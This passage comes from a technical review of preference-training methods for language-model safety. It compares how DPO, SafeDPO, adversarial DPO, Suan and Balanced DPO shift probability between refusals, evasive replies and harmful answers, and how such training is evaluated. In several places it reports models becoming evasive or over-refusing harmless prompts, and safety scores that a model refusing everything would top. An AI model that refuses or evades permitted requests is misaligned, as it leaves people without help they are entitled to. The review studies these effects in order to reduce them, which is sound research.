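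On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma 2B fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. None of the training data rewarded helpfulness over refusal, so the usual conflict between the two goals can't explain these drops.

The models already refused most of these requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Such a pair is like "No" matched with "Never". When training lowers the probability of one refusal, it also lowers the probability of the other, because the two share most of their internal features. The probability then moves to a response unlike either, which may be harmful.

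Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs cause this. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's final hidden states over the tokens of the preferred response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

The score is high when the model represents the two responses similarly, and computing it takes only one pass over the data. Its derivation treats hidden states as freely trainable parameters, which is a large simplification, but the score worked in practice. When it was tested on groups of 512 pairs from a general preference dataset, groups with higher scores always had larger falls in the log-probability of the preferred response. Edit distance, which had been suggested earlier as a way to find risky pairs, did not help.

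The raw score tends to be higher when the rejected response is the longer one. Many safety pairs consist of a short refusal and a long harmful answer, so filtering on the raw score could discard the most useful pairs. Razin and colleagues filtered with a length-normalised version instead.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that refusals dropped again. Adding a supervised likelihood term to the loss also raised the refusal rate, but less than filtering did. Pairs of two refusals and pairs of two non-refusals both tended to score high, and training on either kind alone lowered the refusal rate.

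These results give a second reason for SafeDPO's rule of dropping pairs in which both responses are unsafe. They also show a gap in the rule, which keeps pairs of safe responses even when both are refusals. Adversarial DPO probably removed many such pairs, because it dropped prompts when the judge found both ordinary responses acceptable.

### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trace a different route by which downward pushes do damage. Consider the model's choice of a single next token. A step of size $\eta$ that lowers the log-probability of token $l$ changes the logits by

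$$\Delta z_l=-\eta\,(1-p_l),\qquad \Delta z_i=+\eta\,p_i\quad\text{for every other token }i.$$

As with unlikelihood, the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest logit increase. After softmax, tokens whose logits rose only a little can end up with less probability than before. The table shows two separate examples of a single step with $\eta=1$, one penalising an unlikely token and the other penalising the most likely one.

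| Token | Start | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Pushing down A spreads its probability over the alternatives. Pushing down D takes 0.04 from D, but A gains 0.12, so most of A's gain comes from B and C, which weren't in the training example. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the token being pushed down is already unlikely and the distribution has a sharp peak, as it usually does in a pretrained model.

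In a DPO pair, the upward push on the preferred response cancels these side effects only while both responses share the same context. After the first token where they differ, the model predicts the rejected response's tokens in contexts that do not occur in the preferred response, so nothing there offsets the downward push.

Ren and Sutherland tracked this in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs from the Helpful and Harmless conversations or a general dataset. During DPO, the preferred response, the rejected one, and paraphrases of both all lost probability. To find where it had gone, they summed the log-probability of the model's likeliest next token at each position along the preferred response. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, which means the model gave much more probability to its top choice, whether or not that choice was good. They suggest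 that this also explains why over-trained models repeat themselves. However, eight epochs is a long run, and the safety studies discussed below trained for one.

Later papers give similar explanations. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), on vision-language models, attributes squeezing to rejected responses that the model already gives a low probability. Their loss is small, but their gradient remains too large. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* finds that updates that lower a response's probability make errors grow quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply, and proposes an optimiser that accounts for this curvature.

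Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to fine-tune the model on both responses before DPO, so that the rejected one is no longer unlikely when DPO starts lowering its probability. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model won 69% of comparisons with the standard one when ChatGPT was the judge, and 60% when Claude was. They justify the method by noting that both responses are often reasonable. If the rejected responses were unsafe, the method would first teach the model harmful answers and then rely on DPO to remove them.

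### What this means for a penalty on unsafe responses

A penalty lowers the probability of an unsafe response but doesn't control which other response becomes more likely. Squeezing tends to favour whatever the model was already most likely to write. If that is a refusal, a stronger penalty probably produces more refusals, including needless ones. If it is a harmful answer worded differently from the one in the data, the penalty can make that answer more likely. Generating the reference model's greedy answers to the dangerous prompts shows which case applies and takes little compute.

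The penalties differ in how strongly they lower the probability of text that is already unlikely. Unlikelihood hardly lowers it further, while negative preference optimisation starts every response at full weight. With a safety margin, training can reach the target gap between the safe and unsafe responses even as both become less likely. At $\beta=0.1$ and $\Delta=10$, training meets the margin if the unsafe response's log-probability falls by 100 and the safe one's stays the same, but also if the unsafe one's falls by 150 and the safe one's by 50.

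Unsafe responses that the policy might produce are therefore better training material than ones it is unlikely to produce. This supports Kim and Lee's decision to have the model write its own unsafe responses. It is less clear that they obtained likely ones, because they sampled with a control token and at a high temperature, and the policy may assign very low probability to those responses without the token.

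Sampling both responses from the current model reduces squeezing but does not prevent displacement. When Razin and colleagues sampled this way, the model came to refuse less because both responses in a pair were refusals. A developer can act on both findings by sampling from the current model and keeping only pairs with one safe and one unsafe response.

Squeezing helps explain the penalty in DPO with penalization. Sun applies the penalty to the reference model's greedy response, which is the kind of text that squeezing makes more probable.

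### Terms that hold the preferred response up

Because $Z(x)$ cancels, DPO's loss depends only on the difference in reward between the two responses, not on the absolute level of either. A holding term constrains that level, usually by comparing the preferred response's probability under the trained model with its probability under the reference model.

This changes the problem that training solves. Under the penalised reward, the optimal policy can make a preferred response less likely. In the three-response example with $C=3$, the refusal should rank above the unsafe answer, but its probability still falls from 0.20 to 0.17 because the safe answer is better than both. A holding term counteracts this small, correct fall. That drawback seems acceptable, since practical runs overshoot by far more.

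A more serious mistake is to apply a term that keeps the probability of preferred responses from falling when some of those responses are unsafe, as they are under the original helpfulness labels. Such terms should apply only to preferred responses labelled safe, which SafeDPO's relabelling guarantees.

#### DPO-Positive

Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024. Its loss, as given in *Rethinking DPO* (2025), is

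$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO-Positive}}=\mathbb E\big[-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\lambda\max(0,-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w))\big)\big].$$

The extra term is zero while the preferred response is at least as likely under the trained model as under the reference model. Once the response's likelihood falls below that level, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes $(1+\lambda)\,\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)$. The upward push on the preferred response is then $1+\lambda$ times as strong as the downward push on the rejected one.

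DPO-Positive's penalty term changes the ratio of the two pushes as soon as the threshold is crossed, so *Rethinking DPO* understates its effect in objecting that the term becomes substantial only when the preferred response's probability is close to zero. The paper's stronger objection is that the loss can still reach its minimum by driving the rejected response's probability to zero while the preferred one's merely stays above zero. In the paper's experiments, rejected responses heavily influenced DPO-Positive, as they did DPO, and this can make text from outside the training distribution more likely.

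The holding term can fail because it sits inside the sigmoid, where a large gap between the preferred and rejected log-ratios can outweigh it. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\lambda=5$, suppose the preferred log-ratio is −10 and the rejected one −100. The expression inside $\sigma$ is $-6+10=4$, so the gradient weight is about 0.02 and the preferred log-ratio stays near −10. Adversarial DPO has the same weakness.

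#### An added likelihood term

A term outside the sigmoid avoids this. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, add the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, divided by its length:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb E\Big[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}\Big].$$

The survey by Liu and colleagues describes SLiC-HF and RRHF, two methods from the same period as DPO that combine a ranking loss with a likelihood term on a good response.

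Pang and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. After one round of training with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the model answered 73.1% of problems correctly, compared with 61.8% after DPO on the same pairs. The preferred solutions became more likely during training with the $\alpha$ term and less likely without it. Fine-tuning on the correct solutions before DPO did not help (60.3%), so the term has to be present during preference training. Fine-tuning on correct solutions without DPO was not enough either (65.2%), because it made the wrong solutions more likely too.

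The gain on mathematics may not carry over to safety, but the refusal experiment suggests that it does, since the likelihood term stopped refusals from falling. Better data helped more, which seems right because the term protects one particular refusal and does not correct a pair whose two responses are too similar.

How large $\alpha$ needs to be depends on the rest of the loss. For a 200-token response with $\alpha=1$, the likelihood term pushes the preferred response up with strength $1/200=0.005$. The DPO term at $\beta=0.1$ starts ten times stronger, at $0.1\times0.5=0.05$, and falls to about 0.005 when the implicit-reward gap reaches about 3. With a safety margin of 10, it doesn't fall that far until the gap reaches about 13. Adding a margin without raising $\alpha$ therefore leaves the likelihood term too weak to matter for much of the run.

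*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the setting for TRL, a widely used training library. TRL accepts a list of losses, in this case `sigmoid` and `sft`, with a weight for each. Anyone copying a value of $\alpha$ into other code should check whether that code divides by the response length, because for a 200-token response the difference is a factor of 200.

#### Suan and its bounded regulariser

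Cherednichenko and Klypa designed Suan by choosing the gradient first and working back to a loss. It has two parts:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{Suan}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}+\tau\Big)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\log\cosh\Big(\frac12\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big).$$

The first part compares raw probabilities without a reference model. Although $\tau$ is called a margin, it has the opposite sign to a safety margin, so a positive $\tau$ makes the gradient weight shrink sooner. At the chosen $\tau=1$, the weight is already below 0.05 when the preferred text is $e^2$, or about seven times, as likely as the rejected one. DPO at $\beta=0.1$ keeps training well beyond that point.

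The second part, the holding term, has a gradient coefficient of $\sigma(\rho)-\tfrac12$ for a response with log-ratio $\rho$, which stays between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. A common alternative, half the squared log-ratio, has coefficient $\rho$, so at a log-ratio of −50 it would pull 100 times as hard and could dominate training. The bounded term addresses displacement without causing exploding gradients. It acts on both responses in both directions, so it also resists a rise in the preferred response's probability and pulls a heavily suppressed unsafe response back up.

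If training could set the probabilities of the two texts independently, these forces would balance at a finite point. For a pair that starts far in the wrong order, the preferred text would end up about $e^{-\tau}(2-\beta)/\beta$ times as likely as the rejected one. At $\tau=1$, this ratio is roughly 73 for $\beta=0.01$ and 7 for $\beta=0.1$. The unsafe text therefore keeps some probability, and more of it when $\beta$ is larger, whereas SafeDPO's optimum gives it none.

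The holding terms behave quite differently on a pair whose preferred response has become less likely during training. Suppose the two responses began equally likely, the preferred log-ratio is now −10 and the rejected one −40, and the preferred response has 200 tokens. The table shows the push on each log-probability with $\beta=0.1$.

| Loss | Push on preferred response | Push on rejected response |
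|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.005 | −0.005 |
| SafeDPO, $\Delta=10$ | +0.100 | −0.100 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda=5$ | +0.528 | −0.088 |
| DPO with likelihood term, $\alpha=1$ | +0.010 | −0.005 |
| SafeDPO, $\Delta=10$, with likelihood term, $\alpha=1$ | +0.105 | −0.100 |
| Suan, $\tau=1$ | +0.050 | +0.050 |

DPO has nearly stopped updating the model, leaving the preferred response about 22,000 times less likely than it was. SafeDPO still pushes the preferred and rejected responses apart with equal force on each, so both can keep becoming less likely. DPO-Positive makes the strongest correction in this case, but that correction would weaken if the rejected response became much less likely. Suan no longer compares the two responses and pulls both back towards the reference model.

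Cherednichenko and Klypa plot the likelihood of preferred responses relative to the reference model while Gemma 2 trains on PKU-SafeRLHF. This likelihood falls markedly under DPO and SafeDPO but not under Suan, as the formulas predict. The curves cover one model, and they do not separate the effect of the regulariser from that of the early fading of the comparison, which would also limit the drift. Adding the regulariser to ordinary DPO would separate the two effects. All the methods used the same peak learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ on small adapter weights, and a lower rate might have reduced the fall under DPO.

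Cherednichenko and Klypa also varied $\beta$ on Llama 3.1 8B. At $\beta=0.01$, DPO's output quality collapsed, so its attack success rate was no longer a meaningful measure of safety. Changing $\beta$ in DPO and SafeDPO did not predictably control the distance from the reference model. In Suan, every increase brought the policy closer to the reference model, and quality held up at all the values tested. This is good evidence of low sensitivity to $\beta$. The results also barely changed as $\tau$ went from 0.5 to 3, with attack success between 9.8% and 12.3% on a set of 100 prompts. They report no repeat runs, so sensitivity to the random seed is unknown.

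Comparing raw probabilities makes the gradient weight depend on response length, which is a drawback for safety data. If a 30-token refusal and a 200-token harmful answer both average −1 per token, the refusal starts 170 ahead in log-probability. The gradient weight is then almost zero, so the pair has almost no effect on training. If the lengths are reversed, the weight stays near 1 for a long time. Anyone using Suan can check the starting weights on their own pairs and consider per-token averages if most are close to 0 or 1.

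### Balanced DPO and uneven learning

Balanced DPO changes the balance between pushing the model towards the preferred response and pushing it away from the rejected one, instead of adding a term to steady training. Zhao and colleagues at Beihang University (not the group behind dual-objective optimisation) argue that a model often understands one response in a pair better than the other, overfits to that response, and fails to learn the preference between them.

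An estimate of mutual information, $I(x,y)$, serves as the measure of understanding. It is the model's average uncertainty about the next token of $y$ without the prompt $x$, minus the same average with the prompt. On unsafe prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, the estimate tended to be higher for the preferred, safe response, and on safe prompts it tended to be higher for the rejected one.

To test whether the imbalance matters, they split 20,000 pairs into a half with small differences in $I$ and a half with large differences, and trained Mistral 7B on each with DPO. The imbalanced half produced larger reward gaps during training but a less safe model, by 1.3 percentage points on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests, and by 4 points on the unsafe prompts of XSTest, a difference of only eight prompts. The halves may also differ in other ways, such as response length. The result is still a useful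 warning that a larger reward gap during training can go with a less safe model.

Balanced DPO multiplies the preferred and rejected log-ratios by

$$\lambda_w=\frac{2\,I(x,y_l)^\alpha}{I(x,y_w)^\alpha+I(x,y_l)^\alpha},\qquad \lambda_l=\frac{2\,I(x,y_w)^\alpha}{I(x,y_w)^\alpha+I(x,y_l)^\alpha},$$

with $\alpha=1.5$ (a different $\alpha$ from the likelihood weight). A scaling factor, which training treats as a constant, then restores DPO's usual gradient weight. The resulting gradient is

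$$-\beta\,\mathbb E\big[\sigma(-u_\theta)\,(\lambda_w g_w-\lambda_l g_l)\big].$$

The table gives the percentage of StrongReject requests that received a safe response. CPO combines a contrastive loss with a likelihood term and uses no reference model.

| Training | Qwen2 7B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.51 | 47.12 | 67.52 |
| DPO | 84.03 | 70.29 | 78.85 |
| CPO | 83.71 | 51.44 | 70.83 |
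| SafeDPO | 86.50 | 72.20 | 80.51 |
| Balanced DPO | 92.01 | 73.48 | 85.62 |

Balanced DPO is the safest on all three models, and it scores close to DPO on general tests. Estimating the mutual information added 0.4 hours to a 1.5-hour run. CPO has a likelihood term but its results on Mistral and Vicuna are weak, so such a term doesn't by itself make a model safe, though CPO also lacks the reference model that the other methods have.

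The ablation on Qwen2 may indicate how noisy the scores are. DPO scored 84.03, the balanced weights alone 85.30, the scaling factor alone 86.58, and the two together 92.01. By the published formula, the scaling factor equals 1 when both weights are 1, so a run with the factor alone should match plain DPO. Either Zhao and colleagues kept the balanced weights inside the factor when testing it alone, or two equivalent runs differed by 2.5 points. If the runs were equivalent, balanced DPO's lead of 1.3 points over SafeDPO on Mistral would mean little, while its lead of 5.5 on Qwen2 would still be well above that difference.

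The weights also work against the holding terms on harmful requests, the prompts that matter most. If the safe response to such a request has twice the estimated mutual information of the unsafe one, then $\lambda_w=0.52$ and $\lambda_l=1.48$. The downward push on the unsafe response is then nearly three times the upward push on the safe one, and making both responses less likely by the same factor lowers the unscaled loss, which it never does in DPO. This makes both displacement and squeezing more likely. The good safety scores suggest that neither did serious harm in these runs, but Zhao and colleagues do not report the preferred log-ratios, and they used only the unsafe half of XSTest, which does not measure over-refusal. A developer who tries the method should log $\rho_w$ separately for unsafe prompts, and reduce $\alpha$ or add a likelihood term if $\rho_w$ keeps falling.

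## Testing the claim that penalising unsafe responses stabilises training

Holding terms stabilise DPO by limiting how far the probability of the preferred response can fall. Kim and Lee go further, claiming that the penalty on unsafe responses in adversarial DPO makes training more stable by itself. They support this with an argument about preference labels and one experiment.

### Why mixed criteria might make a model evasive

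Each preference label in this study combines the judge's assessments of coherence, helpfulness, toxicity and evasiveness. Toxicity may decide one pair and coherence the next, but the loss reflects only which response won. Kim and Lee argue that under such unclear criteria DPO settles on evasive answers such as "I don't know", which receive a moderate reward whichever criterion applies. They compare this to mode collapse in RLHF, where a model's answers become less varied. A third response that is always bad for the same reason adds one clear criterion to training, so the policy can learn to avoid harmful responses without avoiding every difficult subject.

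In one of the paper's examples, a user who has just been fired asks for help burning down his boss's house. The DPO model replies with a request for clarification. The adversarial DPO model's reply calls the idea unreasonable, expresses sympathy about the job and advises against violence.

There is good evidence that mixing criteria does harm. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a reward model trained on data with mixed criteria ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating the alternatives. Borda count tends to give too little weight to extremes, so a disastrous answer can be marked down no more than a slightly worse one. They tested this on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, where annotators judged about half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. A reward model trained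 on both halves preferred the harmful response to a safe one on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 3.7% when trained on the harmlessness half alone and 52.4% when trained on the helpfulness half alone.

But in these results the mixture made the reward model too tolerant of harm, whereas Kim and Lee's argument depends on it favouring evasion. To illustrate the difficulty, suppose there are three replies to a hostile question: a harmful answer, a direct rebuttal and an evasive answer. One of their judge's four criteria, chosen at random, decides each comparison between them. The harmful answer is the most helpful and the evasive answer the least. The two safe replies tie on toxicity. The harmful answer and the rebuttal tie on coherence and directness, and both beat the evasive answer on these criteria. The table gives each reply's chance of winning.

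| Reply | Against harmful answer | Against direct rebuttal | Against evasive answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | – | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Direct rebuttal | 0.50 | – | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Evasive answer | 0.25 | 0.13 | – | 0.19 |

The harmful answer does almost as well as the rebuttal, and the evasive answer comes last by a wide margin. Two of the four criteria count directly against an evasive answer.

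The labelling prompt further weakens the argument. One of its worked examples pairs an evasive reply with a toxic one and gives dropping the pair as the correct answer. In a labelled pair printed in the paper, the judge rejects a reply because it is evasive. The labels may still have occasionally favoured short, vague replies, since the prompt asks for the more concise reply when two are equally good. Anthropic's own mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels had no effect, because Kim and Lee replaced both the responses and the labels.

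The proposed mechanism, in which a policy collects moderate rewards for cautious answers, also fits reinforcement learning better than DPO. Reinforcement learning scores the answers that the policy generates, whereas DPO only compares fixed texts, so an evasive answer that appears in no pair can gain probability only as a side effect. The squeezing effect that Ren and Sutherland describe could cause this, because plain DPO's starting model was already evasive in 35.1% of the adversarial test dialogues. Inconsistent labels might make it worse if the upward pushes partly cancel across pairs. I think this is the most defensible version of the argument, but it treats evasion as a form of likelihood displacement, which a holding term might fix just as well.

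A clear criterion is also not enough on its own. In the second attempt that *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* describes, each pair contrasted a good refusal with a harmful answer that the model itself had produced. The labels left almost no ambiguity, but the model still didn't learn to refuse.

### The experiment

Kim and Lee trained Llama 2 7B with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They used only 10% of Anthropic's preference data, plus the 8,000 unsafe dialogues. They trained DPO and adversarial DPO for five epochs each. The best DPO model used $\beta=0.9$ and came after two epochs, while the best adversarial DPO model used $\beta=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.2$ and came after four. They did a single run, with seed 42, because of the cost. Fine-tuning and preference training together took about 17 hours on four A100 GPUs, and labelling took another 12.

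The main test set has 772 dialogues from Bot Adversarial Dialogue, and the other is Blended Skill Talk, a collection of ordinary conversations. The models generated answers at a temperature of 1.2, and GPT-4 assessed whether each answer was coherent, evasive or toxic.

Adversarial DPO starts from a model fine-tuned on the unsafe dialogues, which ordinary DPO would not use. For a fairer comparison, Kim and Lee also ran DPO from that model. All figures in the table are percentages.

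| Training | Unsafe dialogues in fine-tuning | Adversarial: coherent | Adversarial: evasive | Adversarial: toxic | Ordinary: coherent | Ordinary: evasive | Ordinary: toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, Anthropic's original responses | No | 80.6 | 47.5 | 3.2 | – | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | No | 86.0 | 35.1 | 4.7 | 91.3 | 9.4 | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 73.8 | 31.7 | 13.3 | 98.5 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
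| DPO | No | 91.5 | 56.0 | 0.1 | 81.5 | 23.7 | 0.0 |
| DPO | Yes | 89.8 | 41.5 | 0.2 | 87.7 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial DPO | Yes | 92.6 | 33.9 | 1.2 | 98.0 | 2.7 | 0.1 |

When both methods started from the same model, DPO gave toxic answers on 0.2% of the adversarial dialogues and adversarial DPO on 1.2%. That is one or two toxic answers for DPO and about nine for adversarial DPO, so the difference could be due to chance. The paper's text puts all the toxicity rates below 1%, but its table contradicts this. Both methods nearly eliminated toxic answers, and the explicit penalty brought no visible gain in safety over DPO.

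Adversarial DPO was more direct than DPO, with evasive responses in 33.9% of the adversarial dialogues compared with 41.5%. The standard error of that 7.6-point difference is about 2.5 points, so the choice of test dialogues and the randomness of sampling are unlikely to explain it. The 2.8-point gain in coherence is less certain, with a standard error of 1.4 points. The differences were larger in ordinary conversation, at about 8 points in evasiveness and 10 in coherence.

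However, most of adversarial DPO's advantage over standard DPO came from its starting model and the responses that model generated, rather than from the change in loss. Evasiveness on the adversarial dialogues falls by 22.1 points between DPO without the unsafe dialogues and adversarial DPO. Switching DPO to adversarial DPO's starting model and its responses accounts for 14.5 of those points, and changing the loss accounts for 7.6. On ordinary conversation, the split is 12.8 and 8.2. The unsafe dialogues more than doubled the fine-tuning data, from roughly 6,400 dialogues to 14,400, and the extra conversation may have made the model more direct. Someone who adopts adversarial DPO for its directness could probably get much of the benefit from better fine-tuning data.

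The gain in directness also depends on the evasiveness scores, the least reliable of the three measures. Three people checked 300 answers, and their agreement with GPT-4 had an F1 score of 0.843 for coherence, 0.781 for toxicity and 0.704 for evasiveness, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and Lee acknowledge that some people consider an evasive reply to a hostile message appropriate.

### What the training curves measure

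The evidence for stability is a pair of plots. One tracks what Kim and Lee call the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model on the preferred responses. The best DPO model ended at −2.0 and the best adversarial DPO model at 0.06. The value dropped quickly under DPO and declined steadily under adversarial DPO.

A KL divergence can't be negative, so these must be average log-ratios. A value of −2.0 means the preferred responses typically became about seven times less likely, and 0.06 means they became about 6% more likely. (If the plotted values include the factor $\beta$, as implicit rewards do, the log-ratios are −2.2 and 0.2, which changes little.) Adversarial DPO therefore had less likelihood displacement in this run. That is an improvement, but a fall of 2 over a whole response is mild, and these values don't measure exploding gradients or sensitivity to the random seed.

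Some fall is expected in any case. *From r to Q* (2024) points out that for responses sampled from the reference model,

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta),$$

which starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the policy changes. The preferred responses in this experiment were such samples, except that a judge had selected them. Selection means their average can stay above zero if training favours the qualities that the judge liked. So −2.0 could be a sign of trouble, or simply of a policy that had moved further from its starting point.

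The settings alone could explain why DPO moved faster. At the first step, the gradient term for the preferred response has a weight of $0.9\times0.5=0.45$ under DPO. Under adversarial DPO, the weight is 0.25 if the toxic model adds no offset inside the sigmoid, and 0.10 with an offset of 1.4. An optimiser such as Adam would cancel part of this difference, but the two curves still aren't directly comparable.

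Kim and Lee take the rapid drop as a sign that DPO is sensitive to $\beta$, and conclude that adversarial DPO is more stable "across a range of hyperparameters". A rapid drop at one setting can't establish this, because sensitivity is how much the final model changes between settings. The results table contains only the best setting for each method.

The other plot shows the log-ratio of the unsafe responses against the toxic model. This ratio is well below zero before training because the policy has no control token in its prompt, so only the change from the starting value is informative. The two curves for adversarial DPO had similar trends, which Kim and Lee interpret as the model finding a balanced response. Displacement would also produce similar trends, since it lowers the probability of the preferred responses along with that of the unsafe ones.

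### Would another run give the same result?

The original experiment used only one seed, and no independent group appears to have repeated it. Work on other tasks gives little reason to think that DPO is unstable in general. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points over three seeds on reasoning benchmarks, for both plain DPO and its own method. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which used three seeds on three models, adding DPO generally made the political leaning of a model's answers less dependent on the seed.

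Safety measures seem to be noisier. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned each model five times on the same harmless data. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, compared two seeds for three safety-training recipes at every epoch. The harmful-response rate never differed by more than 2.3 points between seeds, but the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts differed by up to 8 points. By the last epoch, the refusal rates differed by at most about 3 points.

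Neither study used DPO, so their figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that chance could explain much of the 7.6-point difference in evasiveness between two single runs stopped at different epochs. The 10-point gain in coherence on ordinary conversation is harder to attribute to chance.

Individual replies are even weaker evidence, so one reply from each model to the man who wants to burn down a house shows very little. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 876 harmful prompts under 20 combinations of sampling seed and temperature, and the model's decision to refuse or comply changed at least once for 32% of the prompts. Averaging over 772 dialogues removes most of this noise, and the standard errors above already include it.

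Related experiments support parts of the case. DPO can make a model safer but less helpful. In *SafeEvo* (2026), full DPO training of a Qwen model almost eliminated harmful answers to the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but the model then refused 34.8% of the harmless ones. More information about harm can also improve DPO when data are scarce. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) sets the margin for each pair from the difference in a toxicity classifier's scores. This clearly beat plain DPO with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, but the gap narrowed with more data. Kim and Lee had at most about 9,600 prompts for their triples, before dropping some and holding out a fifth for validation, so their method's advantage might also shrink on the full dataset.

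### A controlled test

A proper test would start every run from the same fine-tuned model and use the same prompts, preferred responses and rejected responses. It would also match the strength of the training signal. At the published settings, adversarial DPO pushes the preferred response up with a total strength of $\beta+\gamma=0.5$, so the DPO baseline should use $\beta=0.5$ rather than 0.9.

| Training | Third response | What it adds to the comparison |
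|---|---|---|
| DPO, $\beta=0.5$ | None | The baseline |
| Third-response loss, without the toxic model's offset | Another ordinary sample | The effect of any third response |
| Third-response loss, without the toxic model's offset | Unsafe sample | The effect of harmful content |
| Adversarial DPO as published | Unsafe sample | The effect of the offset |
| DPO, $\beta=0.5$, on two kinds of pair | Unsafe sample, used as a rejected response | Whether a new loss is needed at all |

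The loss uses the ordinary reference model in both gaps to remove the offset. The run with a harmless third response matters because Sun penalised greedy answers, which were presumably often harmless, and this improved chat quality somewhat. If a harmless third response makes the model as direct as an unsafe one does, an explicit unsafe class can't be the reason for the directness.

In the last row, 60% of the weight goes to pairs of preferred and rejected responses and 40% to pairs of preferred and unsafe responses. On average, the first update is the same as in the third row: it pushes the preferred response up with strength 0.25, the rejected response down with strength 0.15 and the unsafe response down with strength 0.10. Any later difference arises because each pair now has its own sigmoid.

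None of these runs directly tests the argument about ambiguous criteria, which would require changing the labels. One could remove every pair that contains a toxic response, have the judge relabel the remaining pairs for helpfulness alone, and train a model on them with plain DPO. If mixed criteria cause evasion, this model should be noticeably more direct than one trained on the same pairs with the mixed labels.

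The number of seeds depends on the question. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found that changing only the seed moved a fine-tuned model's benchmark score by up to 7.7 points. They give the usual formula for the number of runs per method needed to detect a difference $\Delta$ in the average, with a 90% chance of success:

$$n\;\gtrsim\;2\Big(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\Big)^2,$$

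where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds. With their $\sigma$ of 4.4 points, confirming a 7.6-point gain in directness would take eight runs per method.

Stability itself takes more runs to test, because it means comparing two spreads instead of two averages. A standard F-test for variances needs about 20 runs of each method to show that one halves the standard deviation between seeds. With five runs of each, it would reliably detect only a fivefold difference. All the runs can share one fine-tuned model and one set of labels, so each takes less than the original 17 hours, and a smaller model would make the whole test practical.

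*SafeEvo* is a good model for the analysis. It trains four seeds per condition and includes a random control of matched size. It then recalculates the difference between the methods on many resamples of the 159 test prompts, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of prompts. Sampling several answers per prompt would further reduce the noise in the safety tests here.

Testing sensitivity to settings requires a sweep in which every method gets the same number of trials, for example at half, once and twice its total strength, with all the results published. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* plots toxicity against the KL divergence from the starting model. Adding evasiveness to such a plot would show whether adversarial DPO produces more direct responses at a given distance from the starting model or just stays closer to it.

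## Measuring safety against refusals and lost helpfulness

A penalty on unsafe responses can lead a model to refuse every prompt or to write only gibberish, and either outcome would earn a perfect safety score. Evaluating the penalty therefore requires measuring at least three things in the same trained model: how often it gives harmful responses, how often it refuses harmless requests, and how good its ordinary answers are.

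### How the usual measures mislead

| Measure | What it counts | How a bad model can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless ratio | Share of responses that a cost model, a judge model or a person marks as safe | It refuses everything or writes nonsense |
| Attack success rate | Share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer | The same, or the attacks are weak |
| Over-refusal | Share of harmless prompts that the model refuses | It complies with every request, including dangerous ones |
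| Helpfulness | Average score, or win rate against another model | Its style suits the judge |

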